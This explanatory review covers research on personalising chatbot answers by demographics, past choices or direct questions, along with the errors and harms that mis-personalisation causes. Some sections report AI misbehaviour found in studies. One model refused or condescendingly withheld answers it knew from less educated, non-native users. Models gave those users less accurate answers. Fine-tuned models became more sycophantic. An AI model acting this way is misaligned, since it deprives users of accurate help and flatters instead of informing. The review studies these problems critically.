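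The newer version, with Claude Opus 5.5, also gives the score for a method that ignores individual differences altogether.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 0.75 after the same adjustment, so a method can score high with little knowledge of the individual. That method falls about 20 percentage points short of people's own consistency. The demographic profile improves on it by one point, the interview by ten, and the interview with survey answers by more than 13. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on the participants' own responses reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographics.

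These results and the Columbia study's were measured differently in several ways. On survey questions, Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. The original version also calculated correlations across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. Suppose nearly all users rate accuracy 7 out of 7 and jokes 2 out of 7. If a model predicts 7 and 2 for everyone, its predictions will correlate highly with almost every user's answers, even though they don't distinguish one user from another.

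The interviews were also more relevant to the test questions. They contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In five economic games, where participants made choices about money, none of the prompted simulations predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. Detailed information about a person therefore seems to help most when it is relevant to what is being predicted.

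Adding interview and survey answers also reduces stereotyping. It lowered the average correlation between attitudes and ideology from 0.57 to 0.38, about 60% of the way to the real figure. Simulations based only on a short self-description matched predictions from the person's demographics more often than they matched the person, by about 16 percentage points, while those based on interviews and survey answers matched the person more often, by about 4 points.

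### Adding traits to what a person has already done

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group traits improve a system's predictions about a person when it already has some of that person's past choices. They studied annotators, people who label text for training software. Annotators often disagree about which comments are toxic, and earlier studies had found that their judgements vary with traits such as age and gender.

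The data were 111,780 ratings that 5,002 annotators in the United States gave to online comments. The basic model had a shared part that processed each comment and a separate output for each annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues added a layer for each group, so all women, for example, shared one layer. As a control, they built a version that assigned annotators to groups at random.

Neither the version with real groups nor the one with random groups was significantly better than the basic model. For women, the basic model scored 62.23 out of 100, the version with real groups 62.25 and the one with random groups 62.41. Group differences may well exist in these data, but each person had contributed at least 20 ratings, and adding traits to those ratings made no noticeable difference. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group rate can still serve as a starting estimate.

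That left open whether traits help with people who are not in the model's training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on five sets of ratings, which scored texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, safety and sentiment. Some versions received each rater's age, gender, race and education, and others received only an identification number.

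For people in the training data, the traits improved predictions about new texts, but the identification number improved them much more. Giving the model both worked about as well as giving it the number alone. For people not in the training data, the traits made almost no difference.

The traits helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique. For them, the profile worked like an identification number, and the model learned one person's habits. A developer who tested the model only on existing users could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had learned how groups differ. Training on real ratings was not enough to make these traits useful for predicting how new people would rate, but the experiments used small models and four traits, so they don't rule out that some profile could help.

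### Predicting a whole population's answers

Profiles are more useful for predicting how a whole population will answer than how each person will. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks using a panel of Dutch households. Giving 34 background facts about each person to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the share of answers it predicted exactly only from 47.8% to 50.7%. But the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers fell from 0.530 to 0.375, where 0 means the two are identical.

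A model can predict a population total correctly while getting many individuals wrong, because individual errors can cancel out. Suppose 52% of group A and 48% of group B prefer short answers, and the groups are the same size. Without demographic profiles, a model might give everyone short answers. It would be right for 50% of users, but it would predict that 100% prefer short answers when only 50% do. With profiles, it might give short answers to group A and long ones to group B. Its predicted total would then be exactly correct, but it would be right for only 52% of users. Similarly, in ecological inference, the estimates for the cells of a table can be wrong even when they add up to the correct total.

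Fröhling and colleagues studied when profiles help models predict the distribution of survey answers. They tested six models on four surveys from the United States and Germany, using 20 questions from each survey, half where people differed most and half where they differed least. Profiles improved the predicted distributions on average. The models with profiles did best on the questions that divided people, while those without profiles did better on the questions where people mostly agreed.

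This is probably because a model's default answer is already a good guess when nearly everyone agrees on a question, so a profile can only make it worse. When people are divided, giving the same answer for everyone produces a badly wrong distribution, and the profile gives the model a basis for varying its answers.

For each question, Fröhling and colleagues built profiles from five facts in the rest of the survey, which could include opinions and habits as well as demographics. The most helpful facts were selected using correlations in people's real answers, so a developer who has only age and sex should expect less benefit. The profiles helped most on divided questions, but that does not make individual predictions reliable there. Jia and colleagues found that exact matches were most common on questions with little variation, where guessing the majority's answer is usually right.

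A language model can also be useful when no survey covers the exact question. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a language model that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model. On questions that neither had seen, its predicted distributions had 12% less error than the statistical model's. Those questions came from families of surveys that the language model had trained on, so answers on an unfamiliar subject, such as how people want an AI system to answer, could be harder to predict.

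Predictions also improve when the model represents disagreement within each group. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, divide a country's population into groups by traits such as age, gender, religion and education. A model writes several different perspectives for each group and predicts a distribution of answers from each one. Averaging these predictions gives the country's distribution. On more than 2,000 survey questions covering 131 countries, the method had 8% to 26% less error than an earlier one that gave each broad community a single distribution.

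When Wu and colleagues allowed only one perspective per group, the error rose from 0.211 to 0.314 for countries and from 0.267 to 0.381 for the groups themselves. The better national figures with more than one perspective therefore did not come only from mistakes cancelling out.

One result suggests the group estimates are still unreliable. By the accounting identity, accurate group rates give the correct total only when the analyst weights them by group size. But Wu and colleagues got slightly better totals by weighting every group equally. They found the model's errors tended to be larger for larger groups, so equal weights reduced the influence of its worst estimates. They intend the method only for populations, not for predicting the beliefs of any identifiable person.

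## Harm to users who are wrongly personalised

Mis-personalisation means adapting a system's output to a preference or need that the user does not have. A system that applies group rates to individuals can do this in three ways. It may put the user in the wrong group, it may use the wrong rate for the right group, or it may get both right for a user who differs from most of the group. These three cases affect different people.

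Suppose 50 of 1,000 users belong to a group in which 80% prefer long answers. Among the other 950, 80% prefer short ones. The table shows the share of users who get the length they prefer.

| | Small group | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers for everyone | 20% | 80% | 77% |
| Groups known, rates right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Groups known, small group's rate wrong | 20% | 80% | 77% |
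| Groups guessed, rates right | 74% | 74% | 74% |

In the last row, the system guesses who belongs to the small group and is right for 90% of the people in each group. It therefore gives long answers to 45 members of the small group and to 95 other people, so about two thirds of the people who get long answers don't belong to the small group. Compared with giving everyone short answers, 27 more members of the small group get what they want, but 57 fewer of the others do, so guessing does worse overall. Whether it is still an improvement depends on how much worse off the small group was to begin with, which the overall average doesn't show.

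An error in a group's estimated rate does harm only when it misidentifies which preference most members hold, and then it harms most of the group at once. This is more likely for small groups because there is less data about them. If the company surveys 1,000 users at random, about 50 will come from the small group, so the margin of error for that group is about ±14 points, compared with ±3 for everyone else. If 60% of each group preferred one length, the survey would show a majority for the wrong one about one time in 13 for the small group and almost never for the rest. The gap is even wider when the rates are estimated from area totals, because regression turns a small error for the larger group into a large one for the small group.

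Even with perfect information, a fifth of each group gets answers of the wrong length. In the small group, these are the ten members who prefer short answers. The single default suited them, but with personalisation they get the wrong length every time the system applies the rule. If a system sets many defaults by group, almost everyone will have at least one that doesn't suit them. For example, if each of ten defaults suits 70% of a group, and the ten preferences are unrelated, fewer than 3% of the members will want all ten.

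### What people wanted and what their chatbots gave them

Users see only the answers they get, so they can rarely tell whether a chatbot has treated them differently from other people. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared answers across users in *Personalization in Practice*. They asked 800 people in the United States to put 13 standard questions to their own chatbots and send back the replies. Half used ChatGPT and half used Google's Gemini, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In a separate survey, 1,200 people each looked at 20 questions from a set of 60 and said which they would want a chatbot to personalise. Both studies took place in April and May 2025.

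Personalisation was most popular for a question about what to cook for dinner, at 66%, and least popular for two questions about Python code, at 21%. When people wrote instructions for a chatbot in their own words, 18% asked it to personalise answers about food, and 22% asked it not to personalise answers about work or professional matters.

Wang and colleagues give the example of people who want a chatbot to take account of their culture when it suggests food but not when it recommends jobs. The survey supports the part about food better than the part about jobs. Participants wanted personal answers to 53% of the questions about employment, and to 63% when the question was how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in an interview. These results needn't conflict with the example, because someone can want an interview answer that draws on their career without wanting their race or sex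 to affect which jobs the chatbot suggests. Only 14 of the 1,200 instructions mentioned demographics.

When the survey asked about race, the answers depended on the task. Black participants most often wanted their race taken into account for a poem about identity and belonging (36%), and white participants most often wanted this for a haircut (27%). Even for these tasks, most people in each group did not want their race taken into account.

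Seven of the questions that people put to their own chatbots also appeared in the survey. Each asked for five recommendations, and Wang and colleagues measured personalisation as the average share of a user's recommendations that were not among the five most common. By this measure, the chatbots personalised films and most other topics more than people wanted, but personalised cuisines and dating apps less than they wanted. The measure is rough, because a chatbot that chose films at random would appear highly personalised, and because a share of recommendations is not directly comparable with a share of people.

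ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer, and Ethiopian food to four. It recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. It recommended an app aimed at queer people to just 14 of the 77 queer users. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether ChatGPT made these mismatches by guessing users' orientation wrongly or by not using it at all.

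Some errors were factual. When users who had not given ChatGPT their name asked whether it knew it, 36 received a name, and 15 of those names were wrong. One participant reported that nothing in ChatGPT's saved memories about them was true. Users can correct such mistakes only if they know where to look, and 68% of the ChatGPT participants had not known that the memory feature existed.

Most of the differences between demographic groups were too small to be statistically significant, but both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods, and there was preliminary evidence that the cards it suggested to men had slightly higher annual fees and the neighbourhoods had slightly higher incomes. US law restricts advertisers from targeting housing and credit ads by sex, but it is unclear how that applies to a chatbot's advice.

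Black participants and women worried more than white participants and men about both stereotyped and generic answers. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind. If these users turn personalisation off, they get defaults that suit the majority, and if they turn it on, they risk getting what the system associates with their group. In the example of 1,000 users, members of the small group who like long answers get short ones when personalisation is off, and those who like short answers risk getting long ones when it is on.

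### Why a test can miss the harm or invent it

Researchers usually test for unequal treatment by describing invented users to a model and comparing its answers. Wang and colleagues did this with two kinds of prompt from earlier research, one that gave the user's name and one that told the model to keep the user's race or gender in mind. With the second kind, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every invented Black user and to 6% of the invented white users. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, got that recommendation.

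Leaving the user out causes the opposite problem. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared replies from 800 real accounts with replies from the same models when they had no information about a user. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of replies without user information, but in only 35% of replies from real accounts. On one medical question with a single correct answer, replies from the real accounts included all four options. Wang, Ho and Koyejo deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this does not show how often personalisation makes a factual answer wrong. The results do mean that a model's laboratory score may not describe what a given user receives.

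The way a test conveys identity matters as much as whether it does. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, signalled the same age, gender or race to seven models in six ways:

- a typical name, placed either in the developer's background instructions or in the user's message
- a direct statement of the trait, in either of the same two places
- an earlier conversation, written either by a real person from the group or by a language model

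The models were versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, along with GPT-4o mini. They answered 1,666 questions, including whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. If a question had a correct answer, it was not supposed to depend on who was asking.

The six cues produced similar answers on the whole, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96, but they led to very different conclusions about bias. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each cue, covering eight tasks and three traits. Only one comparison showed a significant difference between groups when a name in the background instructions conveyed the trait, compared with 20 when the user stated the trait directly.

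Of the six cues, real conversations are the closest to what a chatbot normally has to work with, and they produced significant differences in nine comparisons. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced exactly the same pattern. Real conversations made no significant difference in the other 15 comparisons, but at least one other cue did in 12 of them. An auditor who relied on names could therefore declare an unfair system fair, and one who relied on direct statements could report a harm that most users never experience.

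On two of the tasks, the models' scores for Black and white users shifted one way when their race came from a conversation and the opposite way when they stated it. The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

Weeber and colleagues think a model treats a direct statement as a sign that the user wants the answer to reflect it. That assumption is reasonable when someone asks about a haircut, but not when they ask whether a symptom is serious. The researchers used only five real conversations for each group and did not control their topics, so some of the differences may come from the topic rather than the author's identity. With more than ten million responses in total, a difference can also be statistically significant but too small to affect anyone.

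Telling a system the correct trait prevents it from putting the user in the wrong group, but it can make the other errors worse. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that take speech as input. Most recognised a speaker's gender well, but many misjudged age, especially that of elderly people. Stating the trait in text helped the models tailor answers when users asked for that, but it also strengthened their stereotypes about women and elderly people. These stereotypes had appeared even when the models received only a transcript. Ambilduke and colleagues consider demographic personalisation appropriate only when the user asks for it.

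### Less accurate answers for some users

The right answer to a science question is the same for everyone, though people in different groups may prefer answers of different lengths. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models answer correctly whoever is asking. They placed a short biography of a user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. The researchers also asked every question without a biography.

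GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for users with less education and for users who were not native speakers of English. Accuracy fell most for users in both groups. The models did better overall on the science questions. Claude's accuracy still fell clearly for less educated users, but GPT-4's fell so slightly that chance could explain it. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who’s asking* adds that the falls for GPT-4 and Llama 3 were sharper on the TruthfulQA questions that try to trigger a misconception.

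Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated users who were not native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. The researchers judged about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In one, Claude said the terminology seemed to lie outside the user's experience of life in a small village. Claude could answer the same questions correctly for other people, so it was withholding information it had.

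Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training text may contain prejudice against people who speak English as a second language. People who rate the model's answers during training may also reward those that confirm what they already believe, which would teach the model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less likely to notice. A third possibility is that the model predicts how such a person would answer the question, as it is asked to do in simulated surveys, instead of answering it for them.

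Giving a user a common misconception is worse than giving them an answer of the wrong length, because a user who doesn't know the subject probably won't notice the error, whereas anyone can see that an answer is long.

These results probably overstate what ordinary users of the same models would have experienced. Language models wrote some of the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge may be caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a question. The biographies also state identity directly, and that kind of cue had the strongest effect in Weeber and colleagues' tests. The study first appeared in June 2024, and the companies have since replaced all three models several times, so its figures are not reliable estimates for the chatbots people use now.

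In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a related question on more models. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics on behalf of 100 invented American users. They then scored how similar the answers were across users, where 1 means that every user got facts with the same meaning. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.91. But two users can receive different facts that are all true, so these scores do not show whether less educated users still get less accurate answers.

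### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to predict which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long the account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner has stated. If the model predicts that the owner is a minor, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and advice that encourages unhealthy dieting. ChatGPT applies the same limits when the prediction is uncertain.

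A system that restricts content by estimated age can make three kinds of error. It can mistake an adult for a teenager and block legitimate material, or mistake a teenager for an adult and remove protection. Its rule about which content harms teenagers could also be wrong. Even if the rule is right on average, a vulnerable 19-year-old gets less protection than a resilient 17-year-old.

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The report gives no rate for the opposite error, so we can't tell how many adults are in the restricted version. If a tenth of accounts belong to minors and the system catches 88% of them, adults would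 make up about a third of the people restricted if it also restricted 5% of adults, and about two thirds if it restricted 20%.

How a service treats doubtful cases can matter more than how accurate its model is. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested whether models could tell from recordings that speakers were children. Gemini wrongly judged them to be over 13 in 4% to 10% of its valid answers, depending on the experiment. GPT-4o always refused to answer. A service using GPT-4o would have an error rate for children of 0% if it treated every refusal as a sign of a child, and 100% if it treated every refusal as a sign of an adult.

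OpenAI has chosen to err towards restriction. Its chief executive, Altman (2025), argues in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that minors need significant protection from a new and powerful technology, and that for teenagers safety should come before privacy and freedom. He accepts that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy but considers the tradeoff worthwhile.

The threshold for restricting an account should depend on how harmful each possible mistake is, just as a doctor weighs the harms of undertreatment and overtreatment when choosing between monitoring and treatment. If exposing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the system should restrict any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. About nine in ten people just above that threshold are adults, but restricting them all is still the better policy by this standard. A system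 can therefore misclassify many adults without being badly designed. But the right threshold depends on how easily adults can reverse a mistaken restriction, because that affects how much harm it does.

An adult wrongly treated as a minor can appeal by sending a live selfie or a photo of an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes these within seven days, and that OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it. Some accounts can't use this process. Adults who appeal also have to hand over more personal details to correct a mistake they didn't make, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults complaining about this.

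A selfie is least reliable as proof of age for people close to 18. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which even the best facial age estimates for teenagers were wrong by about 3 to 5 years on average. If errors are similar for young adults, a 19-year-old could easily fail the check. Young adults' habits are probably also the closest to a teenager's, so they may be the adults most likely to need an appeal and least likely to win one with a selfie. An identity document avoids this problem for people who have one.

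Altman says that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even in creative writing. An adult novelist wrongly placed in the restricted version would lose help with such a story until an appeal succeeded.

### Errors that confirm themselves

A wrong group rate can go uncorrected for a long time if the company collects data only on the answers it already gives. Suppose it believes that 80% of a group prefer long answers, but 55% actually prefer short ones. It gives the whole group long answers and asks for ratings. Of those who wanted long answers, 90% give a good rating, and so do 70% of those who wanted short ones, out of politeness. The company sees that 79% of the group is satisfied and concludes that it was right. Short answers would have satisfied 81%, but the company can't see this because it never gave the group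 any.

A system can reinforce its own wrong guess about one user in a similar way. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that a user belongs to group A, and so shows only films it associates with group A. The user picks one. If the system treats such a choice as twice as likely from a member of group A as from anyone else, it doubles the odds each time. After five films, its estimate has risen from 70% to almost 99%. Yet the choices were not evidence that the user belonged to group A, because a member of any group would have had to choose from the same list. To avoid the error, the system would have to take account of what it had offered.

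Age prediction could also, in principle, reinforce its own errors. It relies partly on the topics a person discusses, and the restricted version limits some of the topics that might show that the user is an adult. Age verification breaks this loop only for users who complete it.

The evidence that this happens in chatbots is weak. Wang and colleagues collected each person's replies only once, and the other experiments used invented users, so none of these studies could have detected an error growing over time. In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt showed in simulations that a recommendation system trained on choices it had already influenced can make users' behaviour more alike without serving them better. The simulations show that the mechanism works under their assumptions, but they don't measure how strong it is among real users, who can ignore a recommendation,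 search for something else or tell a chatbot that it has misunderstood them. A company could measure the effect directly by giving a small random share of each group the answers it predicts they don't want.

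## Choosing between a default, demographics, past choices and asking

A designer who wants answers to suit each user can rely on a default, demographics, past choices or asking. A default requires only one overall rate, while demographics require group rates and a way to know each user's group. Past choices describe the user directly but take time to build up, and asking takes up the user's time.

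Much of the evidence on how these four options compare comes from one dataset, PRISM. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries gave their demographics, wrote down how they wanted an AI system to behave, and rated answers from 21 language models, with about 45 ratings per person. Several research teams have since used these ratings to test whether personal information helps.

### Four models compared blind

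Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of these people, from 52 countries, almost two years later to compare four models:

- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as released
- pooled fine-tuning, the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings together
- individual fine-tuning, which adds ten learned vectors for each person that the model reads before that person's message, like ten extra words
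- profile prompting, a generic Llama model with a written description of the user, either demographics alone or demographics plus a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations

Each person had four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent an opening message, saw an answer from each of the four models without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

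| | First choice | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Profile prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled fine-tuning treats every user the same, so it amounts to a better default. It accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and tailoring the model to the individual added only 1.5 points out of 100. The difference in how often users chose each of the two fine-tuned models first was borderline statistically significant.

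Models given a profile with only demographics had a mean rating of 52, compared with 59 for those given a preference summary and 65 for individual fine-tuning. The generic model's mean also works out at about 59, so the summary made little difference to the rating, and demographics alone lowered it by about 7 points.

People also judged which answer felt most personalised, and the models ranked in the same order. The pooled model received no information about the user, yet its answers felt more personalised than those of a model given the user's profile. In 79% of cases, people picked the same answer as their favourite and as the most personalised. A company therefore can't find out whether its personalisation works by asking users whether the answers feel personal.

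### Longer answers and flattery

The models' first answers also differed in length, averaging 262 characters with profile prompting, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the two fine-tuned models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The difference in length alone would give answers from profile prompting 0.82 times the generic model's odds, and Kirk and colleagues observed a ratio of 0.80.

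With answer length controlled for, profile prompting was no longer significantly worse in first choices or rankings. Pooled fine-tuning lost much of its lead, while individual fine-tuning kept a significant one. The profile prompts may simply have made the model's answers terse, so the experiment doesn't show that demographics mislead a model, and it gives no sign that they help either.

People can also prefer longer or shorter answers for their own sake, as in the running example. But a model that learns that people generally favour longer answers has learned an overall rate, which is not personalisation.

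The models were small, and Kirk and colleagues did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. That seems likely for a detailed summary but is less clear for demographics alone, which improved Claude Opus 5.5's predictions of people's survey answers by only one percentage point.

Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily and flattered the user. Another language model scored the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, and the fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on acting like a friend and 0.46 higher on giving specific content. With length held constant, each extra point on these scales went with a rating from people that was 2.3 points higher for sycophancy, 1.1 for acting like a friend and 4.9 for specific content. Multiplying the score differences by these figures suggests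 that specific content accounts for about 2.2 points of the fine-tuned models' higher ratings, sycophancy for 1.1 and acting like a friend for 0.7.

So flattery contributed to people's preference for the fine-tuned models, but it was not the main reason. A few minutes of conversation can't show whether a user is better off after months with a model that agrees with them. A company that trains on ratings will learn, in part, that its users like praise.

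### What people find acceptable

At the end of the experiment, participants rated six ways of personalising on how useful each would be, how much control it left the user and how comfortable they felt with it. Active methods, in which the user deliberately provides information, averaged 74.2 out of 100. Passive methods, which infer preferences from data about the user, averaged 52.5.

The passive average includes two methods that few chatbots use: inferring psychological traits (50) and watching the user's face or eyes through a camera (36). Demographics scored 61, which is 15 points below stated preferences but still on the favourable side of the scale.

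| | Data needed | Effort for the user | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | An overall rate | None | Not measured |
| Demographics | Group rates and the user's group | Little or none | 61 |
| Past choices | Many choices from each user | None for chat history, some for ratings | 64 for chat history, 73 for ratings |
| Asking | A reply | A question to answer | 76 |

The most acceptable methods also demand the most work from users. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) describe giving feedback as a form of volunteer labour and warn that it may fall most heavily on minorities, whose preferences are furthest from the default. Inferring preferences from behaviour spares users this work but increases the risk of profiling them without their consent.

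Stated preferences seem to last. When the returning participants saw the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that the instructions still represented what they wanted, although nearly half made some edits.

### Looking for individual preferences in past choices

If past choices reveal what makes a user different, a model with a separate term for each user should predict new choices better than a model without one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this with reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Their method gives user *u* the score

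score = *e*ᵀ*V*(*w̄* + *δ*ᵤ)

Here *e* is a list of numbers representing the answer, and *V* turns it into scores on a few qualities. The weights *w̄* are how much users in general care about each quality, and *δ*ᵤ is how far this user departs from them. Setting every *δ*ᵤ to zero gives everyone the same model, so comparing accuracy with and without these terms shows how much they contribute.

Eldagla and colleagues tested 200 people from Community Alignment, a larger collection of preferences, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared weights predicted about 3 percentage points more of the held-out choices than the original reward model did. Removing the individual terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They also found no reliable benefit from the individual terms on PRISM, which has about a tenth as much data per person.

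Adding individual terms did not improve predictions for new users. The model correctly predicted 66.6% of their choices using only the shared weights, 65.4% after learning from five of a user's own choices, and 66.1% after learning from 50. With so few choices, the model partly fitted noise.

The researchers checked that the method could find individual preferences by testing it on data where they had set those preferences themselves. When they altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users wanted opposite things, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. In a fully synthetic population, each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. The method can therefore detect strong, opposed preferences, but it might miss weaker ones or ones that its representation of the answers doesn't capture.

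Eldagla and colleagues also explain why an earlier method, LoRe, had seemed far more accurate. Its released code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists. This left brackets and quotation marks around every rejected answer, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. When they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

### Groups learned from choices

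A company can also group users by what they seem to want instead of by age or sex. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from a system that does this. The system reads some of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a set of criteria, and uses them to score new answers. It also sorts users with similar descriptions into 50 clusters. It can score an answer several times for the user, score it again using the histories of similar users in the same cluster, and average the results.

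The results below are for PRISM, using Llama 3.1 8B. Each test involves predicting which of two answers a person preferred, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information and training | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no personal information | 52.0% |
| Untrained judge, demographics | 53.0% |
| Untrained judge, past choices | 56.2% |
| Pooled training, no personal information | 63.3% |
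| P-GenRM, the user's past choices | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 attempts for the user | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 attempts for the user and 8 from similar users | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 attempts from similar users only | 57.7% |

Demographics again added about one point, and past choices added four. As in PRISM-X, the largest step came from pooled training.

The clusters seem to matter little. Adding similar users to 16 attempts for the user raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but making 32 attempts for the user without them did almost as well, and the difference was smaller than the margins of error. Using 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 64.6%. Similar users alone gave worse predictions than pooled training with no personal information, so even a group built from people's preferences was a poor substitute for the person's own history.

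In a separate test on part of the PRISM data, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 different information about each user. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with instructions the user had written. These stated preferences helped about twice as much as demographics, but both gains were small.

These gains don't necessarily contradict the null result. Zhang and colleagues used a version of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered to keep the choices where personalisation was most likely to help, whereas Eldagla and colleagues used the unfiltered data. P-GenRM also reads the text of past choices, which may contain information that fixed numerical scores leave out. But we can't attribute all of its 2-point lead over pooled training to personal information, because P-GenRM also had extra training in how to reason about answers.

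### What a null result can mean

When individual terms add nothing to a model, it may be because people want much the same thing. Most users prefer a clear, correct answer, for example, and when users agree like this there is nothing to personalise.

People's choices are also noisy. In PRISM-X, the model a person rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time, even though they gave both judgements in the same session. This much inconsistency can make a real preference hard to detect.

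There may also be too little data. Suppose a user prefers short answers but picks the shorter of two only 60% of the time, because the answers differ in other ways too. After five choices, there is a 32% chance that the user has picked the longer answer more often. After 50 choices, the chance is about 6%.

A company can investigate each explanation. It can measure the noise by showing people the same pair of answers twice. If the problem is too little data, accuracy should improve for users with longer histories. Eldagla and colleagues found no such improvement on Community Alignment, even among people with at least 250 comparisons, so lack of data is a less likely explanation there than on PRISM.

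Even then, the result applies only to the preferences in the data. PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so people with different concerns asked different questions, and a pooled model that adapts to the question may already capture some of their differences. Individual habits clearly matter in some tasks. In the ratings of offensiveness and politeness that Orlikowski and colleagues studied, each rater's identification number improved predictions far more than demographics did.

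### When a question is worth asking

Asking avoids the difficulty of reading preferences from choices, but each question is a nuisance. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this trade-off. A user has *n* yes-or-no preferences about a piece of work, such as an email or a travel plan. The system asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest, getting *B* wrong. The user's benefit is

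*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess. Users come from two clusters with opposite preferences, except that each preference has a probability *p* of being reversed. One reply therefore also says something about the preferences the system hasn't asked about.

Suppose there are ten preferences, *p* is 10% and the clusters are equal in size. With no questions, the system gets half the preferences wrong and *U* is 5. If it asks one question and assumes that the user belongs to the cluster the reply suggests, it gets an average of 1.62 of the other nine wrong, and *U* rises to 7.38. Asking a second question would lower *U*.

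Now suppose 90% of users belong to one cluster. If the system asks nothing and gives everyone what the majority wants, *U* is 9 for the majority, 1 for the minority and 8.2 on average. If it asks one question and follows the reply, *U* is 7.38 for both groups. Asking lowers the average, so a system that maximises the average won't ask. This leaves the majority slightly better off than if the system had asked, but the system gets almost nothing right for the minority.

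A designer who cares about inequality can give more weight to the users who do worst. Park, Donahue and Raghavan tried this with 5,000 people's preferences for ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average result. As they gave more weight to the worst-off users, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. But more questions are not always fairer. In the basic model, where a question counts as much as a wrong guess, asking about everything would give every user zero benefit.

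The model assumes that the system knows how common each preference is, which ecological inference often fails to establish. It also assumes that every user finds questions equally tiresome.

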